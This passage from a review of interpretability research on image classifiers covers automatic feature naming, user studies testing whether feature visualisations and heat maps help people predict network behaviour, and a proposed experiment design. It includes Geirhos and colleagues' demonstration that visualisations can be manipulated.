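Players of Deep Reveal named what the cluster maps highlighted. Bianchi and colleagues raise the possibility that language models could do this instead. The method would then scale considerably better, because every new picture has its own clusters to name, and a model could name them while a user waits, which a crowd cannot do.

The methods in this section would not work directly on Deep Reveal's cluster maps, because they name a channel from its responses to many pictures, and a cluster map comes from a single picture. The obvious substitute is to show a model the visible part of the photograph and ask what it contains. Describe-and-Dissect works from crops in a similar way, and Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute its poor results to the crops, which can be misleading or hard to recognise out of context. Another option is to fix the weights of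 a cluster's feature maps, treat their weighted sum as a single channel, and run LINE on it. This would test a name like "steeple" on new pictures, which Deep Reveal never did.

Automatic naming would still be transparent, but in a different way. Deep Reveal keeps the players' answers, while LINE records every name, score and picture, as well as the language model's stated reasons. The scores are useful evidence, but the reasons are less useful. The model's reason for "parallel bars" was that the top concepts had "a focus on parallel bars", and it proposed "dumbbell" and "barbell" again although its instructions ruled out repeats.

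Losing independence would matter more. Players can share a misconception, but they did not learn from the same pictures and captions as the software that checks them. If an image-text model associates rails with trains, it may name a rail channel "train", and a similar model may then confirm the name. Oikarinen and colleagues found that SigLIP's automatic scores ranked the methods much as people did, so these scores are a reasonable first filter, but they needed human votes to establish this.

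Checking a channel name costs 72 cents, so people could check a random sample of 200 names for $144. At that price, there is little reason to drop human judges even when the naming is automatic. MAIA's names cost about as much to produce as to check, at $65 for the 100 ResNet channels and $116 for the 100 transformer channels.

Features are harder to name when the images are specialised. LINE needs a language model that can supply the right terms and a generator that can draw them, and Zaigrajew and colleagues warn that both may be missing for medical and satellite images. Crowd workers do not know the terms, and Oikarinen and colleagues caution that the workers' votes may favour simple names over correct technical ones. For a network that grades eye disease, doctors would have to supply the names and check them.

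## Experiments on whether people can use pictures of features

Most user studies so far collected opinions, as the 165-person survey on INV did. To measure usefulness, researchers need a task with right and wrong answers, so they can compare people's scores with those expected from guessing or with those of people who had no explanation. The best-known experiments of this kind date from 2020 to 2023. They tested pictures of single channels or heat maps for a whole prediction, and almost never a display of several layers.

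### Drawing what a channel responds to

One way to picture what a channel detects is to show the photographs that activate it most, as Zeiler and Fergus did. Another is feature visualisation by optimisation, which creates a synthetic picture. The software starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the channel's activation:

$$x \leftarrow x+\eta\,\nabla_x a(x)$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $a(x)$ is the channel's average activation, and $\eta$ sets the size of each step. The network's weights stay fixed.

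For a simple edge filter with −1 down its left column and 1 down its right, the gradient at a single position is the filter itself, so every step darkens the left side of the patch and brightens the right until the software has drawn an edge. In deeper layers, the gradient changes as the picture changes, and the plain method produces something close to noise. Researchers therefore add constraints, such as shifting and rotating the picture slightly between steps. The results look much better, but it isn't obvious that they still show what the channel responds to in photographs.

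### Synthetic pictures against photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether reference pictures help people predict what activates a channel in GoogLeNet. Participants saw two photographs, one that activated the channel very strongly and one that activated it very weakly. They had to pick the one with the strong activation, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They also saw reference pictures for the channel, which were either synthetic images or other photographs. After each answer, participants learned whether they were right.

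| Participants | Reference pictures | Synthetic | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | nine strongest and nine weakest | 82% | 92% |
| 23 | nine strongest and nine weakest | 72% | 91% |
| 23 | one strongest | 64% | 73% |

Without any reference pictures, the ten participants in the first experiment scored close to 50%. Synthetic pictures therefore helped, but photographs helped more, and people also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. The size of the photographs' advantage in accuracy is less certain, because the score for synthetic pictures differed by ten points between the two experiments. People who knew about CNNs did no better than people who didn't.

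Photographs may have an unfair advantage because the test pictures are photographs too. If the reference pictures and one of the test pictures all show dogs, a participant can match the dogs without knowing whether the channel detects ears or fur. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are meant to show how channels behave on natural pictures. That is a good reason to prefer photographs for prediction, but a high score doesn't prove that participants identified the feature.

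Scores were high across most layers, so people can evidently use pictures from early layers when they see one channel at a time with plenty of examples. Participants did not have to work out how a channel feeds the next layer or contributes to the class, the two things a layer-by-layer display is supposed to show.

In a related task, people predict the effect of a change. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, 2021), participants judged how covering part of a photograph would change a channel's activation. They were right 60% of the time with no visualisation and 68% with synthetic pictures, and simpler visualisations worked about as well. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a similar test with 174 people that included MACO, a newer optimisation method. The choice of method significantly affected how often people were right.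 But the test used only units of the output layer, so it doesn't show whether better synthetic pictures would help people with features in earlier layers.

### A feather detector that draws doughnuts

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can make its synthetic pictures show almost anything. They took a GoogLeNet unit $F$ that responds to feathers and a unit $D$ that responds to doughnuts. They then trained a small classifier $E$ to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic picture, which is easy because the two look so different. The altered unit $A$ combines the three. With a large constant $k$, the circuit amounts to

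$$B=\mathrm{ReLU}(D-kE),\qquad C=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(F-k(1-E)\big),\qquad A=B+C$$

Suppose $k=100$, and a photograph of a feather gives $F=8$ and $D=0$. Since $E=1$, $B$ is 0 and $C$ is 8, so $A$ responds just as the feather unit would. A photograph of a doughnut with $D=9$ and $F=0$ gives $A=0$. But during feature visualisation $E=0$, so $C$ is 0 and $A$ equals $D$. To raise $A$, the software draws a doughnut.

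Geirhos and colleagues did this for every unit in the last layer, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small change to the circuit, they could make a unit's picture show the Mona Lisa. A second method, which needs no classifier, gave all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly the same picture and left accuracy unchanged.

The experiment shows that a clear, recognisable picture can be unrelated to how a unit responds to photographs, and that looking at the picture won't reveal the problem. This matters more than the risk of tampering, since few people would have a reason to alter a network this way. A prediction task like Borowski and colleagues' would expose the problem, because people who relied on the doughnut would pick the wrong photographs, but asking people whether the picture was clear would not, because it is clearly a doughnut.

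Geirhos and colleagues also checked an ordinary GoogLeNet. They made a synthetic picture for each class and compared the activations it caused in every layer with those caused by photographs of the same class. On their scale, two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The synthetic pictures scored roughly 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third. A synthetic picture of a cat therefore activates the "cat" output largely through different features than a photograph of a cat does.

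This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a synthetic picture of a class to trace that class's features through the layers. It doesn't contradict the findings of Borowski and colleagues, who made a separate picture for each channel in the middle of the network.

The method also has a mathematical limit, because it looks for the picture with the highest activation, and we can't infer much about a function's other values from where it peaks. For example, two channels might respond to striping, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. One channel's activation rises steadily from 0 to 1, while the other's stays at 0 until the striping reaches 0.95 and then rises sharply to 1. Both have the same strongest and weakest pictures, but at a striping of 0.5 their activations are 0.5 and 0. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing these two extremes cannot guarantee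 a better prediction than always guessing the midpoint. They recommend using synthetic pictures to form ideas about a network, not to confirm them, and always looking at photographs as well.

The proof is about guarantees, so the pictures may still help with the networks people actually train. In practice, it is mainly a reason for caution about weak and moderate activations, which Borowski and colleagues' task left out.

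### Are newer networks easier to read?

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated Borowski and colleagues' task with nine networks. These ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and included two networks trained on 400 million pictures paired with text. More than 1,900 people took part on Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each network, at least 63 people who passed the quality checks answered 40 questions each, giving about 30 answers for each of 84 channels.

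People were right about 80% of the time for every network when given photographs as references, and synthetic pictures were less useful for all of them. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and some were slightly harder. In most networks, a channel's depth had little relation to how easy it was to interpret. In the two networks trained on 400 million pictures, later layers were clearly easier to interpret than early ones, so a layer-by-layer display of such a network might be hardest to follow at the start.

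The score of 80% depends on the extreme test pictures. Zimmermann and colleagues made the task harder for channels in two networks by taking test pictures from the 99th percentile of activation. In a collection of 50,000 pictures, such a picture would still rank around 500th. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as references and fell almost to 50% with synthetic pictures. People could learn from the reference pictures what a channel responds to most strongly, but much less about its usual behaviour.

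A newer experiment showed that even the 80% overstates what people understood. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongest reference photographs with ones from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the feature. If the task worked as intended, people should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% with a ResNet-50 and 53.6% with a ViT-B/32 vision transformer, presumably because they could still rule out the photograph that looked like the weakest examples.

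The new baselines change the comparison between the two networks. Zimmermann and colleagues had found ResNet-50 easier to read than the transformer, at 83% against 80%. Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses, because the transformer scores about 26 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 about 23. But ResNet-50's higher baseline also leaves less room for improvement. As a share of that room, the gains are 23/40 for ResNet-50 and 26.4/46.4 for the transformer, or about 57% in both cases, so a tie seems the safer conclusion.

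Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with tasks that people can't solve by ruling out a wrong option. Participants saw a synthetic picture of a feature, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and heat maps showing where in each photograph it was active. They then either clicked where they expected the feature in a new photograph or described the feature in words. The features came from the last layer of six vision transformers and were separated with sparse autoencoders to avoid channels with several meanings. The analysis covers about 13,400 answers from 377 people.

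In the table, a location score of 50 corresponds to clicking on a spot with average activation. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of a feature were.

| Network | Training | Location score | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | class labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | class labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | pictures with text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
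| DINOv3 | pictures alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | pictures with text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | pictures alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

The four general-purpose networks at the bottom of the table all scored below ViT-B, a network of about the same size. This result extends the 2023 finding that newer networks aren't easier to interpret, even though it casts doubt on the method behind that finding. Confidence ratings alone would have ranked DINOv2 first, but people located its features least accurately and described them least consistently.

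Features that were active in a small area were easier to locate and describe. The heat maps supply both the measure of area and the correct location, which could exaggerate the link, but area also predicted how closely people's descriptions agreed. With only six networks, these correlations are uncertain. If the link holds for CNNs too, cluster maps that cover a steeple should be easier to use than maps from early layers that respond to edges all over the picture. This experiment can't test that because it used only one layer per network.

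### Where, but not what

The experiments above concern single features, whereas Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether heat maps help people predict a classifier's answer. Participants studied five pictures with the network's answers and, in most groups, a heat map for each. They then predicted its answers for seven new pictures without heat maps, and repeated both steps twice with new examples. Withholding the heat maps during the test matters because a heat map might give away the answer even if participants had learned nothing about the network.

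Colin and colleagues ran this experiment with three pairs of classes: huskies and wolves, two families of leaves, and kit foxes and red foxes. For each pair, they split about 240 people into eight groups. One group saw no heat maps, and another saw heat maps that did not depend on the network. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The next table gives the average over the three tests for most of the groups.

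| Heat map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Unrelated to the network | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| Plain gradients | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |

Heat maps helped most with the huskies and wolves. The researchers had deliberately trained that network on biased pictures, so it relied on the background, such as snow or grass. Grad-CAM raised people's accuracy by about 21 points, and occlusion and SmoothGrad also gave significant gains. For leaves, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients gave significant gains. Grad-CAM's gain of 7.4 points was not significant, but it was close to the 8.2 points for integrated gradients, so the ranking of methods on leaves means little.

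No heat map helped on the fox task, which differed from the other two tasks in that the highlighted regions of its two classes looked very similar. Colin and colleagues first used a removal test to check whether the heat maps were less faithful on this task, and found no pattern that explained the failure. On the two tasks where heat maps helped, those that did best on the removal test were among the least useful. The simplicity of the heat maps did not explain the difference between tasks either.

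Their explanation is that a heat map shows where to look but not what to look for. Knowing that the ears matter doesn't help much when both foxes have ears. The cat's nose example had the same problem, and here there is evidence that it affects people's performance.

The evidence comes from only one pair of foxes, though, which the researchers chose because the network often confused the two. Another possible reason for the failure is that the network has no simple rule for telling them apart. If so, even a perfect display of its features might not help anyone predict its answers. A layer-by-layer display of what the network detected would be a good way to distinguish between these explanations, but the experiment included only heat maps for the whole prediction.

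### Judging whether a prediction is right

A doctor or a driver usually needs to know whether a particular prediction is correct. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people judge this, using 19 studies with 50 people each. (The first author is not the Kim who introduced TCAV.) They compared Grad-CAM with three networks designed to be interpretable. BagNet adds up evidence from small patches of the picture. ProtoPNet compares parts of the picture with learned example patches, and ProtoTree does the same in a series of yes-or-no steps.

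In the first task, people saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct, so random guessing would give 50% accuracy. The researchers hid the class names and used bird species for many of the studies to stop people from relying on what they already knew.

| Method | Pictures | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
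| BagNet | birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | birds | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | birds | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| Grad-CAM | ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet | ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% |

People accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. With Grad-CAM on birds, they accepted wrong predictions almost as often as correct ones. If half of those predictions were wrong, people would judge only 52.6% of them correctly.

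Kim and colleagues' results show that these explanations gave people little help in noticing wrong predictions. The researchers also conclude that explanations make people trust predictions, even wrong ones, but the results don't quite show this. There was no group without explanations, and people may tend to say yes either way. With the class names hidden, a group without explanations would have had nothing to judge, so the researchers compared the scores with chance.

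In the second task, people saw explanations for four possible classes and chose the one they thought was correct, so guessing would give 25%. With Grad-CAM heat maps on birds, they were right 71.2% of the time when the network was right, but only 26.4% when it was wrong. When people were asked separately which class the network had chosen, they answered correctly 53.6% of the time in the cases where the network was wrong. The heat maps therefore helped people somewhat to identify the network's choice, but barely helped them judge whether it was right.

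The results for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree are less reliable. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE asks for fine-grained ratings of vague concepts, hides the networks' similarity values and presents the example patches differently from how the networks use them. Some simplification was unavoidable because the ProtoTree network has 511 decision points and up to ten steps per prediction, which overwhelmed people in trial runs. Kim and colleagues therefore let participants make only the last two decisions.

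Those trial runs give reason for caution about layer-by-layer displays. A nine-column INV is a different kind of explanation, but people also have to follow a long sequence to read it.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies tested whether people who see the full sequence of layers predict the network's errors better than people who see only a final-layer map. The border test for CRP came closest. In that test, explanations of individual features worked better than heat maps, but participants already knew which artefact to look for. INV would suit an experiment comparing the two groups well because it already has a simplified version that shows only the last layer.

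1. **Pictures.** Use one pair of classes where location reveals the network's rule, such as the huskies and wolves, and one where the classes share the same parts, such as the foxes. For each pair, choose pictures so that the network gets half of them wrong.
2. **Groups.** Recruit everyone from the same pool and assign them at random to one of four groups: no explanation, the last layer only, the full hierarchy, or a full hierarchy from a network with random weights. The last group shows whether a bigger display helps merely because people spend longer looking at the pictures. Each person sees only one kind of display, so that nothing they learn from one carries over to another.
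3. **Training.** Every group studies the same pictures, with the true class, the network's answer and the group's own explanation.
4. **Test.** Everyone then sees the same new pictures with their true classes but no explanations, and says whether the network will get each one wrong. Showing an INV at this stage could give away the answer, because Deep Reveal's players wrote their labels while trying to guess the class.
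5. **Score.** Average the share of errors that a person predicts and the share of correct answers that they recognise. Someone who always trusts the network then scores 50%, the same as someone who guesses.

The groups would need to be larger than those in the heat map experiments. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, about 35 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups, but detecting a 5-point difference would take about 140 per group. Four groups of 140 for each of two pairs of classes makes 1,120 people. Paying each person $2.95, as Colin and colleagues did in 2026, would cost about $3,300, or more if the full hierarchy takes longer to study.

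If the full hierarchy helps people see what the network detected, its advantage over the last-layer map should be larger for the foxes than for the huskies and wolves, where location is enough. INV may fail on the foxes because it could put the shape and colour of an ear in the same cluster. A fifth group using a CRP graph, which can separate overlapping features, would show whether such a failure is due to INV or to layer-by-layer displays in general.
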